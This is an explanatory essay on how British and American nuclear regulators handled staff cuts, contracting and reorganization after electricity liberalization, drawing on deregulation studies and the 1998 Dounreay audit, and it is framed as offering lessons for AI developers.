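# Managing organizational change in nuclear power after electricity liberalization, and its lessons for AI developers

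## Electricity liberalization and the organizations that run nuclear plants

Management of organizational change is a nuclear safety practice. Before a company that runs nuclear plants restructures, cuts staff or hands work to contractors, it assesses how the change could affect safety, much as it would assess a change to the machinery. The practice took shape in the 1990s, when governments opened electricity supply to competition and the owners of nuclear plants began to cut costs. Companies that develop advanced AI systems also reorganize under commercial pressure, so the practice may hold lessons for them.

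Britain has settled rules for changing a physical part of a nuclear plant, such as a valve. Every nuclear site licence carries the same 36 standard conditions, listed in the *Licence condition handbook* (2017) from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national safety regulator. Condition 22 covers changes to existing plant. The company must grade each proposed modification by its importance to safety, document why it is safe, and halt the work if the regulator orders it to. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for its inspectors, defines modifications broadly to include repairs, replacements, altered procedures and changes to safety-related software. The top grade goes to any change that could substantially raise the radiological risk if it were badly conceived or carried out.

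Losing a hundred engineers is harder to assess than changing a valve, because nobody can test a department against a specification. A company could also hardly manage itself if it had to justify every resignation to an inspector. But ONR expects each company to keep a "design authority", a group of people who understand the plant's design well enough to review and authorize changes to it. When contractors do the design work, that group has to act as an "intelligent customer", meaning that it knows enough to specify the work, supervise it and judge the result. If the hundred engineers include the design authority, the company loses the people who would have reviewed the valve change.

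### Who answers for safety

*Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body, states that the company holding a plant's licence, the licensee, has the prime responsibility for safety throughout the plant's life and cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have duties of their own, but a licensee that pays another firm to maintain its pumps is still responsible for the pumps. The first duty the IAEA lists for licensees is to establish and maintain the necessary competences, so on paper the skills of the staff were always part of the licensee's responsibility. In the 1990s, it became uncertain whether anyone would check those skills before a reorganization or only afterwards.

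Regulators differ in how closely they supervise. Most British licence conditions set a goal and leave the company to decide how to meet it, as ONR's *LC 14* explains. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes far more detailed rules. Researchers led from the University of Wisconsin compared the two systems in the NRC's 2001 report *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*. They counted about six regulatory staff per reactor in Britain and about 17 in the United States, and found that companies and inspectors had more cooperative relations in Britain. The British system relies heavily on the company's own competence, so a loss of competence would harm it more than the American system.

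The central document in the British system is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a facility is safe enough for a stated use. It supports each claim with an argument and evidence. A claim might be that the reactor core will stay cool if a pump fails. The argument would be that a second pump, on a separate power supply, takes over, and the evidence would be calculations and test records. British law also requires the company to reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable, and the safety case must show that it has. The nearest American counterpart is the Final Safety Analysis Report.

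Safety cases cover people's work as well as equipment. They can depend on an operator taking a particular action after a fault, or on technicians inspecting and testing equipment at fixed intervals. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors to check that the company has identified such requirements and can trace them into practice at the plant. A staff cut can therefore make a safety case untrue even if the equipment has not changed.

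The IAEA uses the term "safety culture" for the attitudes and behavior that govern how an organization treats safety. It includes commitment at every level from the leadership down, clear accountability, and measures that encourage people to ask questions and discourage complacency. Inspectors can read a safety case at a desk, but they have to judge safety culture by watching how people behave. For instance, they might look at whether a technician who fears for his job still reports a fault that will stop production.

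### What the international bodies can require

Much of the written guidance on organizational change comes from international bodies that cannot give orders to power companies. The IAEA's safety standards bind the agency in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. Because regulating nuclear safety is a national responsibility, governments otherwise choose whether to adopt the standards, and many have. Treaties such as the Convention on Nuclear Safety do bind the states that join them, and those states can use the standards to assess how well they are meeting their obligations.

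INSAG, the IAEA's group of senior safety experts, has less power than the agency to compel companies to act. It recommends the principles on which the agency should base its standards, and a recommendation becomes law for a power company only if a national authority writes it into a rule. The IAEA's director general saw the need for such a committee in 1985. The IAEA Bulletin's *The New INSAG* (2004) describes how the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group dropped the word "Advisory" but kept the acronym when it took on the task of addressing industry, regulators and the public as well as the agency. By the time of the IAEA's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the word had returned, along with the aim of advising the director general. The group has at most 18 members, who serve four-year terms and speak for themselves, not for their governments or employers.

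The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a grouping of mostly wealthy market democracies. It also works by giving advice. In *Nuclear Regulatory Challenges Arising from Competition in Electricity Markets* (2001), it wrote mainly for national regulators and asked them to consider whether they needed new strategies. Britain and the United States acted on the same advice differently.

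### How a plant earns its money

For most of the twentieth century, an American electric utility was a regulated monopoly. It had an exclusive franchise to serve an area, and in exchange, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation* recounts, state commissions and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) closely controlled its prices, or rates. The commission usually added up the utility's operating expenses, the year's depreciation and a permitted return on invested capital, then set rates expected to bring in that total. If a utility hired ten more engineers, it entered their salaries as an operating expense, and customers paid as long as the commission considered the expense prudent.

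In 1984 the NRC, the safety regulator, stopped reviewing the finances of regulated utilities that applied for operating licences, because it assumed the rate system would supply the money for safe operation. In its *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997), the NRC reported no significant case in which a rate regulator had refused money for safety-related operation or decommissioning. It also warned that a licensee that no longer met the legal definition of an "electric utility" would have to prove its financial fitness again.

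According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International's account of the NEA's report, a plant in a fully competitive market earns only the market price for its electricity. If that price falls below the plant's costs, no commission makes up the difference. The salaries of the ten engineers now reduce the owner's profit, as does the cost of a safety improvement, which the company could once have passed on to its customers almost automatically.

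Competition also meant that a utility that had built an expensive reactor under the old rules might never recover the cost at market prices. The industry called these unrecovered sums stranded costs. *Economic Deregulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (Jackson, 1997) described remedies then under discussion, including exit fees for departing customers and faster depreciation of nuclear plants before full competition arrived. Shirley Jackson chaired the NRC, and her audience included the chief executives and chief financial officers of many of the companies it licensed. She told them that their financial decisions would now matter more to safe operation.

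### Britain and the United States open their markets

Britain's electricity industry was state-owned before liberalization. The Central Electricity Generating Board ran the power stations of England and Wales. Margaret Thatcher's government published its plan to privatize the industry in 1988, and the Electricity Act followed in July 1989. Ministers had planned to sell the reactors and most of the conventional stations together as one large company, because they thought a large owner could better bear the costs of nuclear waste and decommissioning. Nobody could determine how large those costs were in the time available. Late in the process, the government withdrew the reactors from the sale and placed them in two state-owned companies, Nuclear Electric and Scottish Nuclear.

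The government went ahead with privatizing the rest of the industry. It sold the regional distribution companies in December 1990 and 60 percent of the two large fossil-fuel generators in March 1991. In the new wholesale market, the Pool, generators declared each morning which stations would be available the next day and bid a price for each. The government protected nuclear power from full competition. The regional companies had to buy all the nuclear electricity on offer, and a levy of about ten percent on sales of fossil-fuel electricity supplied more than half of Nuclear Electric's revenue in 1990. The government did not privatize the newer reactors until 1996, when it sold them as British Energy. It kept the oldest, the Magnox reactors, in public ownership because they were costly to run and carried large bills for spent fuel.

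The United States began from private ownership. According to the NRC study, about 300 medium-sized and large investor-owned utilities generated and sold most of the country's electricity, and each typically controlled everything in its area from the power station to the meter. Congress opened the way to change with the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 and, more decisively, the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which gave FERC the authority to order the owners of transmission lines to carry other companies' power. In 1996 FERC went further with Order 888, a general rule on open access to the lines. According to the Committee on Electric Utility Regulation (1997), a group of energy lawyers, the order required utilities to charge separately for generation and transmission and to keep their power marketing apart from their grid operations. A companion rule, Order 889, dealt with a shared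 information system for access to the grid.

These orders created wholesale competition. Each state decided whether households and firms could choose their supplier, and by 2001 about half the states had passed laws allowing it. American reactors were therefore exposed to competition at different times and to different degrees, and the NRC expected that some might never be exposed to it.

Neither country deregulated safety. The laws changed who could sell electricity and how its price was set, but the nuclear regulators kept their powers. This is why "restructuring" is the preferred term for the British reforms in the NRC study. Safety regulation in Britain grew somewhat, with two more inspectors, a new layer of management assessment and a new licence condition on organizational change. In the United States, Jackson said that the NRC would not prescribe how the industry restructured but had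 to make sure the changes did not harm safety. She considered competition and safety entirely compatible, provided that restructuring took safety needs into account.

The consulting firm Schlissel Technical Consulting had complained that the draft of the NRC's policy statement avoided the main issue, whether economic deregulation and public safety were compatible. The NRC replied in the final version that deregulation "does not preclude" adequate protection. Under this modest claim, a badly managed company could still let safety slip, a possibility that the commission said concerned it.

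### What a day of output is worth

Some invented figures show how the new incentives work. Suppose a plant with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts (MW) sells its power at $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Each day at full output it earns

1,000 MW × 24 hours × $30 = $720,000,

and it loses that sum for each day it is shut, if one ignores the small saving on fuel. Suppose too that the owner can cut 100 posts that cost $100,000 a year each. The cut saves $10 million a year, which is the revenue from about 14 days of output.

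Competition therefore rewards both staff cuts and reliable running. An owner who cuts the 100 posts without losing output saves $10 million a year. If the cut leads to three extra weeks of shutdown each year, because maintenance falls behind or nobody left on site understands a recurring fault, the owner loses about $15 million, more than the cut saved. Both effects were weaker under the old cost-based rates, because a commission would eventually have passed much of the saving, and often much of the cost of a shutdown, on to customers.

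The industry usually defends competition by arguing that it rewards reliability. An editorial in Nuclear Engineering International reported that many utilities argued the most profitable plants were also the safest, so profit and safety did not conflict. It quoted Jackson, who partly agreed. She thought the best plants did well on both, but that what mattered about a "lean and mean" company was "how they get there".

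The same arithmetic shows where the argument is weak. Prices in a competitive market swing widely. If a shortage drove the price to $300 per MWh, a manager who stopped the reactor for a day to investigate an odd reading would give up $7.2 million in output. The incentive to keep running encourages managers to maintain the turbine well, but it can also encourage them to put off a shutdown that safety calls for. Some safety equipment, such as the emergency diesel generators, earns nothing on an ordinary day.

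The $10 million saving is certain and appears in the next annual accounts, whereas the loss may be a small added chance of a long shutdown some years later. If the staff cut raised the yearly chance of a 140-day outage by ten percentage points, the expected loss would be 14 days of output a year. That would cancel the whole saving, but in most years the accounts would show only the gain. The calculation also leaves out the harm that a serious accident would do to people who live near the plant.

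## How competition affected safety: the causes and the measured results

Job cuts can harm safety through their effect on the remaining staff, who may be overworked or may not know why an earlier engineer fitted a pump in a particular way. Competition also put pressure on plants through the use of contractors, mergers, shortage of money and the wish to keep shutdowns short. In most of these cases, the harm could take years to appear.

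Much of the evidence comes from outside American nuclear power. Electricity competition in the United States had barely begun when the NRC commissioned its 2001 study, so Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin and her colleagues examined American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power, which had gone through the change earlier. According to the study, the government had once regulated both prices and safety in the airline and railroad industries. It had lifted the economic controls more than 20 years before, and economists had since studied the results closely. Airlines also resemble nuclear plants in having highly trained operators, advanced equipment and rare accidents that can kill many people. British nuclear power was the closest match, although it had started from public ownership. The team rejected telecommunications because safety is a secondary concern there, and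 trucking because it is less centralized and technically simpler.

For each industry, the team read the published work and then interviewed managers, safety regulators and union representatives. *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape*, a university news article (Meiller, 2001), reports that the team read more than 250 documents. The team did no statistical analysis of its own, and some companies were reluctant to discuss equipment failures and human performance. The NRC had also asked mainly about harmful effects. The study can therefore show that a kind of harm has happened, but not how common it is.

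### Staff cuts, lost memory and contractors

When a plant cuts staff, it still has as many tests and repairs to do, so the remaining workers put in more overtime or postpone some jobs. Suppose a tired technician tests a backup pump and forgets to reopen a valve. The plant runs normally on the main pump, and nobody may notice the mistake until that pump fails. Errors of this kind can accumulate for years while production figures remain good. Overtime and the maintenance backlog are therefore useful leading indicators, measures that can reveal problems before an accident happens.

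Federal investigators found that inadequate staffing and fatigue contributed to major American railroad accidents, and safety regulators for the railroads and British nuclear power worried about rising overtime. In nuclear plants, human error is the direct or main contributing cause of about two-thirds of reported incidents, according to VTT's *Organisational Factors*, the final summary of ORFA, a European research project coordinated by the Technical Research Centre of Finland (VTT). The summary adds that organizations could have prevented a large proportion of these errors by taking proper precautions.

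Staff cuts do more damage when they remove the employees who know the most about the plant. Companies often shrink through early retirement, which avoids layoffs but removes the longest-serving employees. The company then loses corporate memory, meaning its knowledge of how its systems were designed and run, and why. In *Learning Organizations for Nuclear Safety*, Wahlström, Wilpert and colleagues identified early retirement schemes at nuclear companies as a threat to this memory. They also noted that young people were becoming hesitant to join the industry and that many universities had cut back nuclear engineering training, so a plant could not count on hiring people with the knowledge it had lost.

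An engineer might propose removing a pipe support that seems to serve no purpose, not knowing that the pipe shook loose without it. The drawings would show the support but not the reason for it, and the colleague who remembered the reason might have retired three years earlier. The company could not have measured the loss of his knowledge when he left, and it would matter only when someone needed to ask him a question.

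Airlines, by contrast, lost experience because they grew quickly. Fares dropped after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and passenger numbers eventually rose so fast that airlines ran short of experienced pilots. Among new pilots at the major airlines, the share with under 2,000 flying hours rose from 1 percent in 1983 to 13 percent in 1986. Turnover at some commuter and regional airlines exceeded 100 percent a year. After an Air Florida jet crashed in Washington in 1982, federal investigators listed the crew's limited experience flying jets in snow and ice among the contributing factors.

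Across the industry, the rate of accidents from pilot error was twice as high in 1986–88 as in 1979–85, though still lower than before deregulation. The timing fits a delayed effect of pilot inexperience. But one study that Bier's team reviewed found that pilots in accidents after deregulation had as much flight experience as those in accidents before it, so the link remains unproven.

Some airlines also cut their engineering departments, which brought in no revenue. Critics in the industry feared that these airlines would come to depend on aircraft manufacturers for advice about what to buy and how to maintain it. Hardly anyone had studied whether such cuts affected safety.

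The use of contractors raises a similar worry, because the company still has to judge the work but gradually loses the people who used to do it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, considered contract maintenance harder for an airline to monitor than its own, and contract maintenance workers contributed to the crash of a ValuJet airliner in 1996. Yet the team found little or no statistical evidence linking contractors to higher accident rates in aviation. Here too, the harm might come late. If the first contractors are the plant's former employees, they bring their knowledge with them, and the company may discover how much it depends on them only when they retire. By then it may no longer be an "intelligent customer", able to judge the work it buys.

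### Mergers, money trouble and short shutdowns

A merger forces two organizations to agree on one set of procedures, and people make mistakes while they learn them. After the airlines Republic and Airwest merged, all of Airwest's DC-9 pilots had to switch to Republic's procedures on a single day. Confusion over the fuel pumps may have contributed to a 1983 incident in which a Republic flight dropped from 35,000 to 13,000 feet without power before the crew restarted the engines. At USAir, the rate of pilot deviations (actions that might break a regulation) roughly doubled after a merger with two other airlines, then fell gradually over the next five years.

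Mergers can also set employees against each other. When Republic later became part of Northwest, its staff resented their lower pay and what one of them called "narrow-minded procedures". Some disabled baggage carts and stole radios from ground crews. Nobody suggested that they had endangered a flight, but a nuclear plant relies on technicians to report mistakes, including their own, and they are less likely to do so when employees are hostile to each other. Much of this harm comes soon after the merger, while people are adjusting. Harm can also appear later if the new owner drops a local practice that used to prevent a rare fault.

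The evidence on shortage of money also comes from airlines, but it is more statistical. Using data from 1957 to 1986, the economist Nancy Rose found that a rise of five percentage points in an airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) was associated with an accident rate about 5 percent lower and a fatal accident rate more than 15 percent lower. The link was strongest among small airlines. An earlier study of 1963 to 1970 found no significant link, but a federal board protected airlines from bankruptcy in those years.

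Why financially weak airlines had more accidents is less clear. They may have skimped on maintenance, though across the industry maintenance spending hardly changed with profits. Eastern Airlines, which was financially weak, was fined $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986. Prosecutors later charged it with falsifying records and flying improperly maintained aircraft, and it admitted some of the charges, but nobody traced an accident to the violations. Bad management might also explain both the losses and the accidents.

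Bier's team still advised treating financial difficulty as a possible leading indicator of safety problems. This seems sensible, since a regulator can see a bad balance sheet long before neglected equipment fails.

Pressure for short shutdowns affects maintenance more directly. A reactor of the usual American type has to shut down periodically to refuel, and crews use the time for inspections and repairs that they cannot do while it is running. At the 1,000 MW plant in the earlier example, each day saved is worth $720,000. A manager can save days by preparing better, but also by inspecting fewer pipes or leaving a repair until the next refuelling. A small crack missed as a result may take years to break through the pipe wall, and by then the manager may have moved to another job. Airlines felt similar pressure between flights. A mechanic at a major airline said, "Most mechanics are concerned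 about safety; most production supervisors are concerned about schedule."

### How competition can make a plant safer

A plant can shorten its shutdowns without skipping work. Under the old rates, a utility had less reason to hurry because its profit did not depend on how efficiently it ran the plant (Benson, *Unbundling the Atom*, 2019). Once each idle day costs the owner money, the owner has good reason to order spare parts in advance, rehearse difficult repairs and find out why the same pump keeps failing. These habits can also prevent accidents, since a fault that stops production may be the first step towards one. Emergency shutdowns also stress equipment, so a plant that has fewer of them suffers less wear.

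Less maintenance does not always lead to more failures. One of the aviation studies, by the economist Kennet, followed the complete histories of 42 aircraft engines of two types between 1964 and 1988. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines longer between major overhauls, but neither type failed more often, and one failed less often. Airlines may have been overhauling engines more than they needed to before deregulation, and each overhaul gives a mechanic another chance to make a mistake.

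Railroads changed more drastically. After deregulation, their annual capital spending on track rose fivefold while employment fell by half. Many aspects of rail safety improved, especially those that depend on the condition of the track. The owners had a commercial reason to repair bad track because it delays trains and so reduces revenue. A prediction of the railroads' safety based only on staff numbers would have been largely wrong.

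American reactor owners also invested where it was profitable. Lei, Tsai and Kleit (2017), in *Deregulation and Investment in Generation Capacity*, found that the owners of deregulated reactors were more likely to invest in power uprates, which let a reactor run above its original power limit, in some cases by up to 20 percent. The finding is evidence against the idea that these owners underfunded their plants across the board, but it does not show that they spent as freely on safety equipment that earns no revenue.

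Mergers can also improve safety. A company that specializes in running reactors can send an expert to whichever of its plants has a difficult fault, while a utility with a single reactor may not have such an expert.

### Safety records after deregulation

Airlines and railroads generally had better safety records after deregulation. At the major American airlines, the accident rate fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 per 100,000 departures in 1975–78 to 0.39 in 1979–89. The rate of accidents from equipment failure fell to less than a third of its earlier level in the first years after deregulation, then rose by about half. But airline accident rates had already been falling for decades, and Rose found no statistically significant evidence that they fell faster after deregulation.

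Safety differed greatly between airlines. One study put the risk of death per flight at 1 in 870,000 on new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones, but the figure for the new airlines was based on only three fatal accidents. Congress's auditors, who later had more data, found that new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures in 1990–94, compared with 0.36 for established ones. The higher rates appeared after the first year of operation, and the auditors suggested that the new airlines had expanded their fleets faster than their organizations could handle.

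Bier's team warned against expecting nuclear plants to improve in the same way, because favourable conditions may have hidden some harm in all three industries. Aircraft and training were improving anyway, and airlines may have had wide enough safety margins before deregulation to lose some safely. Pilots may also have become more vigilant to make up for cost-cutting by others. Railroads became more profitable, largely because they could now abandon unprofitable routes, and their safety regulator was becoming more active.

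In Britain, subsidies protected the nuclear companies' finances in the years after privatization, and without them the companies might have cut more staff. The nuclear inspectorate also planned for the change and monitored its effects. Even so, problems with downsizing and contractors led the inspectorate to impose a new licence condition.

The American nuclear industry could not count on such conditions. The airline industry had already changed under deregulation while its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shrank. Before deregulation, many airlines had followed internal rules stricter than the FAA's, and as they relaxed those rules, government inspections mattered more. But the FAA lost 18 percent of its field inspector positions between 1981 and 1984, and the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4.5 in 1976 to 1.5 in 1985. ValuJet later had an incident rate 40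 percent above average, yet the FAA inspected it only about a third as often as new large airlines in general.

The NRC had also shrunk, losing roughly 20 percent of its staff and budget in the seven years before the study, according to Meiller. Bier told Meiller that the speed of change could itself create safety problems, especially during a transition such as a rapid staff cut or a merger.

### What European managers and regulators reported

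People inside the European nuclear industry described organizational problems that do not show up in accident rates. The ORFA project ran from August 1998 to December 1999 with partners from seven countries, including the British and Swiss safety regulators. The partners surveyed nuclear utilities and regulators, then discussed their draft conclusions with 68 participants, mostly senior managers and regulators, at a seminar in Madrid.

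Plants were cutting staff and outsourcing work while they also needed people to replace obsolete control equipment and meet regulators' growing demands for proof of safety. Many had moved decisions to lower levels of the organization. This motivated employees by giving them more control over their own tasks, but at some plants it also caused confusion and blocked the flow of information. VTT reports that reviews of organizations commonly find that somebody already knew about a weakness, but the information did not reach anyone who could act on it. A reorganization that removes the manager who used to pass on such news could unintentionally make this worse.

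Engineers can calculate how a pump failure would affect a reactor, but the ORFA partners knew of no comparable method for a reorganization. Existing reviews of organizations often seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the organization. The seminar concluded that no method could guarantee that an organizational change was adequate, but that the company still had to justify the change. The partners wanted companies to weigh uncertainties and hidden costs alongside the expected benefits. Nobody had tested these conclusions against accident data, but they deserve some weight because the managers and regulators in Madrid, whose interests differ, agreed with many of them.

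LearnSafe, a successor project that began in November 2001, included nuclear companies from Finland, Germany, Sweden and Britain. Its researchers asked managers and safety experts what challenges they expected in running their plants safely. Wahlström and colleagues wrote that electricity prices barely covered the operating costs of nuclear plants and that shareholders' demands made managers plan less far ahead. Companies were saving on both people and new technology, even though better equipment is one way to cope with a smaller staff.

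The LearnSafe team saw a manager's job as balancing competing demands, such as safety and efficiency or tradition and renewal. One of its hypotheses was that plants perform well when their managers recognize these conflicts and handle them deliberately. The researchers had collected only about half their data when they wrote, so they described the pressures on plants but did not measure the effect on safety.

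### What the American reactor data show

The American market later provided a better test because economists could compare two groups of reactors. About half passed from regulated utilities to independent companies that sold power at market prices, while the rest stayed with the utilities.

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared the reactors' output. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011), describes 40 years of data on individual reactors. Deregulation and consolidation of ownership were associated with an increase of about 10 percent in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. Market prices may not explain the whole increase, because the two changes happened together, and by 2012 three companies controlled a third of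 American nuclear capacity.

According to the summary, the gain was ten percentage points, or about 36 days of full output a year. At the 1,000 MW plant in the earlier example, those days would bring in about $26 million, more than two and a half times the saving from cutting 100 posts. In their 2011 working paper, Davis and Wolfram put the value for the whole industry at about $2.5 billion a year. An owner could therefore gain more by running a plant well than by cutting staff, though it could also try to do both.

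Shorter outages could come from better planning or from skipped inspections, so output figures alone can't show whether safety improved. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) instead compares the safety records of reactors that were sold with those of reactors that utilities kept, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the utilities' reactors. The method assumes that the sold reactors would have had the same fall of 0.2 without the sale, and attributes only the remaining 0.2 to the sale. The estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

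Hausman concluded that safety had improved after the sales, even though output had risen. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reported declines in measures including fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation, and "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction). She called the individual estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are rare, but the results held up when she varied the statistical model. In an earlier draft, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2011), she was more guarded, finding that safety had not deteriorated and had in some cases improved.

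Later work weakened the case that the sales improved safety. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems of method and data in the research on initiating events, counting only unplanned emergency shutdowns. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller and less significant, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their points in *Comment*. Still, a result that depends on two years is fragile, so it is safer to say that these measures show no deterioration after the sales than that the sales made reactors safer.

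A comparison of sold and unsold reactors would also miss any harm from staff cuts that affected both groups equally. Utilities that kept their reactors may have cut staff too, in case competition reached them later. This is plausible, since the NRC study reported in 2001 that downsizing had already begun among American nuclear owners.

Counts of minor events also depend on how openly plants report them. In France, plant managers declared more than 19,000 safety events to the regulator between 1997 and 2015. *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) treats the managers' openness as a major problem in interpreting these figures. A plant may report fewer events because it has become safer or because its employees have become more afraid to speak up. Emergency shutdowns are harder to conceal because the reactor stops supplying electricity.

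### Why minor events are a poor guide to severe accidents

The most important risk is that of a catastrophe. Hausman acknowledged that nobody can measure this risk directly, so she had to assume that the number of minor events rises and falls with it.

Severe accidents are too rare to count. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) offers one estimate of how rare. With 388 reactors in operation, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* gives a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as the one at Fukushima in Japan every 60 to 150 years. Taking the shorter period, 388 reactors running for 60 years make 23,280 reactor-years. If the risk is constant, a 50 percent chance over that span means a yearly risk for each reactor of

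0.693 ÷ 23,280 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 34,000, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Fifty sold reactors running for ten years make 500 reactor-years. The chance that none of them would have such an accident is about 98.5 percent. If the sales had doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 97 percent, so ten years without a disaster would reveal almost nothing about whether the risk had doubled. A regulator who waited for accident statistics to condemn a reorganization could wait for decades.

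Minor events are common enough to count, but they can move in the opposite direction from the risk of a severe accident. A severe accident usually begins with some initial fault and becomes severe because the backup equipment, or the people operating it, also fail. Suppose a reactor has 0.8 emergency shutdowns a year and one in 20,000 of them ends in damage to the core. Better planning then reduces the shutdowns to 0.6 a year, but neglect of the backup equipment raises the chance of core damage to one in 10,000. The yearly risk of core damage is

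0.8 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00004 before the change, and

0.6 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00006 after it.

Commercial pressure could plausibly reduce emergency shutdowns while raising the risk of core damage, because a shutdown costs the owner money at once and neglecting backup equipment may not. The number of shutdowns would then be a poor guide to accident risk. Aviation has a similar problem, as near collisions between aircraft correlate only weakly with actual accidents.

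An owner's financial incentive to prevent accidents is also too weak where the harm would be greatest. The Fukushima accident had caused an estimated $166 billion in damage by 2015, and limits on liability mean that an owner would not pay the full cost of such a catastrophe. Hausman therefore considered private incentives inadequate and thought her favourable result depended heavily on a regulator that could shut down unsafe plants. She also warned that the result might not hold for a plant about to close, because an owner with no future profits to protect might skip some repairs.

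## British privatization and the licence condition on organizational change

A regulator that cannot wait for accident statistics has to judge a reorganization by examining the organization itself. British inspectors tried this in 1995, the year before the government sold the newer reactors, and accepted the companies' plans. The companies started cutting staff soon after the sale, and the inspectors had to go back to find out how much expertise they had lost. In 1999 the inspectors added a condition on organizational change to every nuclear site licence.

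The inspectors worked for the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), which did the job that ONR does now. It was part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national authority for safety at work.

### New licences for 16 sites

The government published its plan for the reactors in May 1995. HSE advised early on that such a large change would alter the basis for the existing licences. Nuclear Electric and Scottish Nuclear would therefore need replacement licences at all 16 of their reactor sites, and HSE aimed to issue them by March 1996. The NRC study, which relied here on interviews with the inspectors and on their audit reports, notes that this was easier because British law did not require a public hearing before HSE reissued a licence. About 60 inspectors worked on the project at some point.

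Each company had to submit a "safety management prospectus" describing its structure, finances, technical staff, and the managers responsible for safety. The prospectus also covered the parent company and the central engineering offices that supported the power stations. The company had to keep it up to date as part of the safety case, so an inspector could compare a proposed reorganization with the existing structure. American safety analysis reports also describe a plant's management, but in less detail, and the descriptions quickly become outdated.

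British Energy, the new parent company, would own Nuclear Electric and Scottish Nuclear but would not hold a licence itself. This posed an unfamiliar problem, because it could squeeze their budgets without bearing the legal duty for safety. HSE accepted the arrangement only after British Energy gave assurances that it would not prevent the two companies from meeting their licence obligations.

NII made about 50 baseline inspections in 1995 and early 1996. In some, inspectors examined a single topic, such as emergency planning, and in others they judged a site's plan for carrying out the restructuring. They mainly wanted to know whether the proposed organization would be adequate compared with the existing one.

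They also insisted that the companies stay safe during the transition. Staff began to practise their new roles before the legal split, an arrangement called "shadow trading". Some sites needed special care because their reactors would belong to different companies. At Sizewell, a fence went up between the old Magnox station and the newer reactor, and the two owners had to sign contracts so that each could use the emergency centre and fire brigade the stations had shared. NII required four emergency exercises to test the new arrangements.

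All the companies promised to change as little as possible, and neither Nuclear Electric nor Scottish Nuclear proposed an overall cut in staff during the review. NII knew that cuts might follow but chose not to set a minimum number of staff in advance, because it thought the company should assess any later reduction and show that it was safe. This was consistent with the British preference for setting goals, but it meant that NII had approved an organization that the new owners could soon shrink.

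### The cuts after the sale

Three months after privatization, both companies began large programmes of staff cuts, Vision 2000 at Nuclear Electric and Route 21 at Scottish Nuclear. British Energy announced that it aimed to reduce staff by 25 percent.

The companies had a procedure for controlling such changes, which British Energy had created in 1996 in response to NII's concerns. Inspectors who examined it in 1997 and early 1998 found it generally acceptable and believed it would leave the companies with enough people if managers applied it rigorously.

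The power stations appeared to be doing well. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at British Energy's reactors fell from 2.8 to 2.7 per 7,000 hours of operation between 1996–97 and 1997–98, and workers' radiation doses fell too. Bier's team visited Sizewell B in July 1999 and saw no sign of delayed maintenance. The site manager told them that a forced shutdown had become so expensive that he would "rather have the job done slowly but right". However, reportable abnormal events rose from 3.9 to 5.8 per station. The company thought this might be because a new "blame free" policy had encouraged staff to report more.

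None of these figures measured much of the work in the central engineering offices, where British Energy was making most of its cuts. Engineers there wrote and checked safety cases, and a station could run smoothly for years on work that departed colleagues had already done.

### Dounreay, 1998

NII's first big audit of this period was at Dounreay, a state-owned research site in the far north of Scotland with three reactors and plants for making and reprocessing nuclear fuel. Its operator, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), had been required to run commercially since 1986. After the government decided in 1988 to close Dounreay's prototype fast reactor, UKAEA's staff fell by 39 percent in five years, from about 13,600 to 8,300. Most of its engineering and scientific support staff left. Managers believed that contractors could do even the preliminary design work.

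In 1994 UKAEA divided itself into three parts so that the government could later sell two of them. According to the NRC study, the inspectors saw little evidence that anyone had considered which skills the remaining part would need to hold the site licence. UKAEA filled the gaps in skills with contractors, some of which managed other contractors.

The audit followed an accident in May 1998, when a digger cut a power cable and left the fuel plants without power for 16 hours (The Irish Times, *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*). A minister told Parliament that the terms of reference included "the effects of contractorisation" and relations between Dounreay and UKAEA's head office (Hansard, 1998). NII and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency spent three months on the audit and made 143 recommendations.

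The inspectors found that UKAEA had failed to remain an intelligent customer and had in effect given up control of safety management to its contractors. Some of the people responsible for safe operations were not UKAEA employees. Staff roles and reporting lines were defined inconsistently across the site, and the safety documents had not kept up with the reorganizations. UKAEA also paid bonuses to the individuals with the fewest reported safety incidents. The inspectors worried that this would lead people who already feared for their jobs to report fewer incidents.

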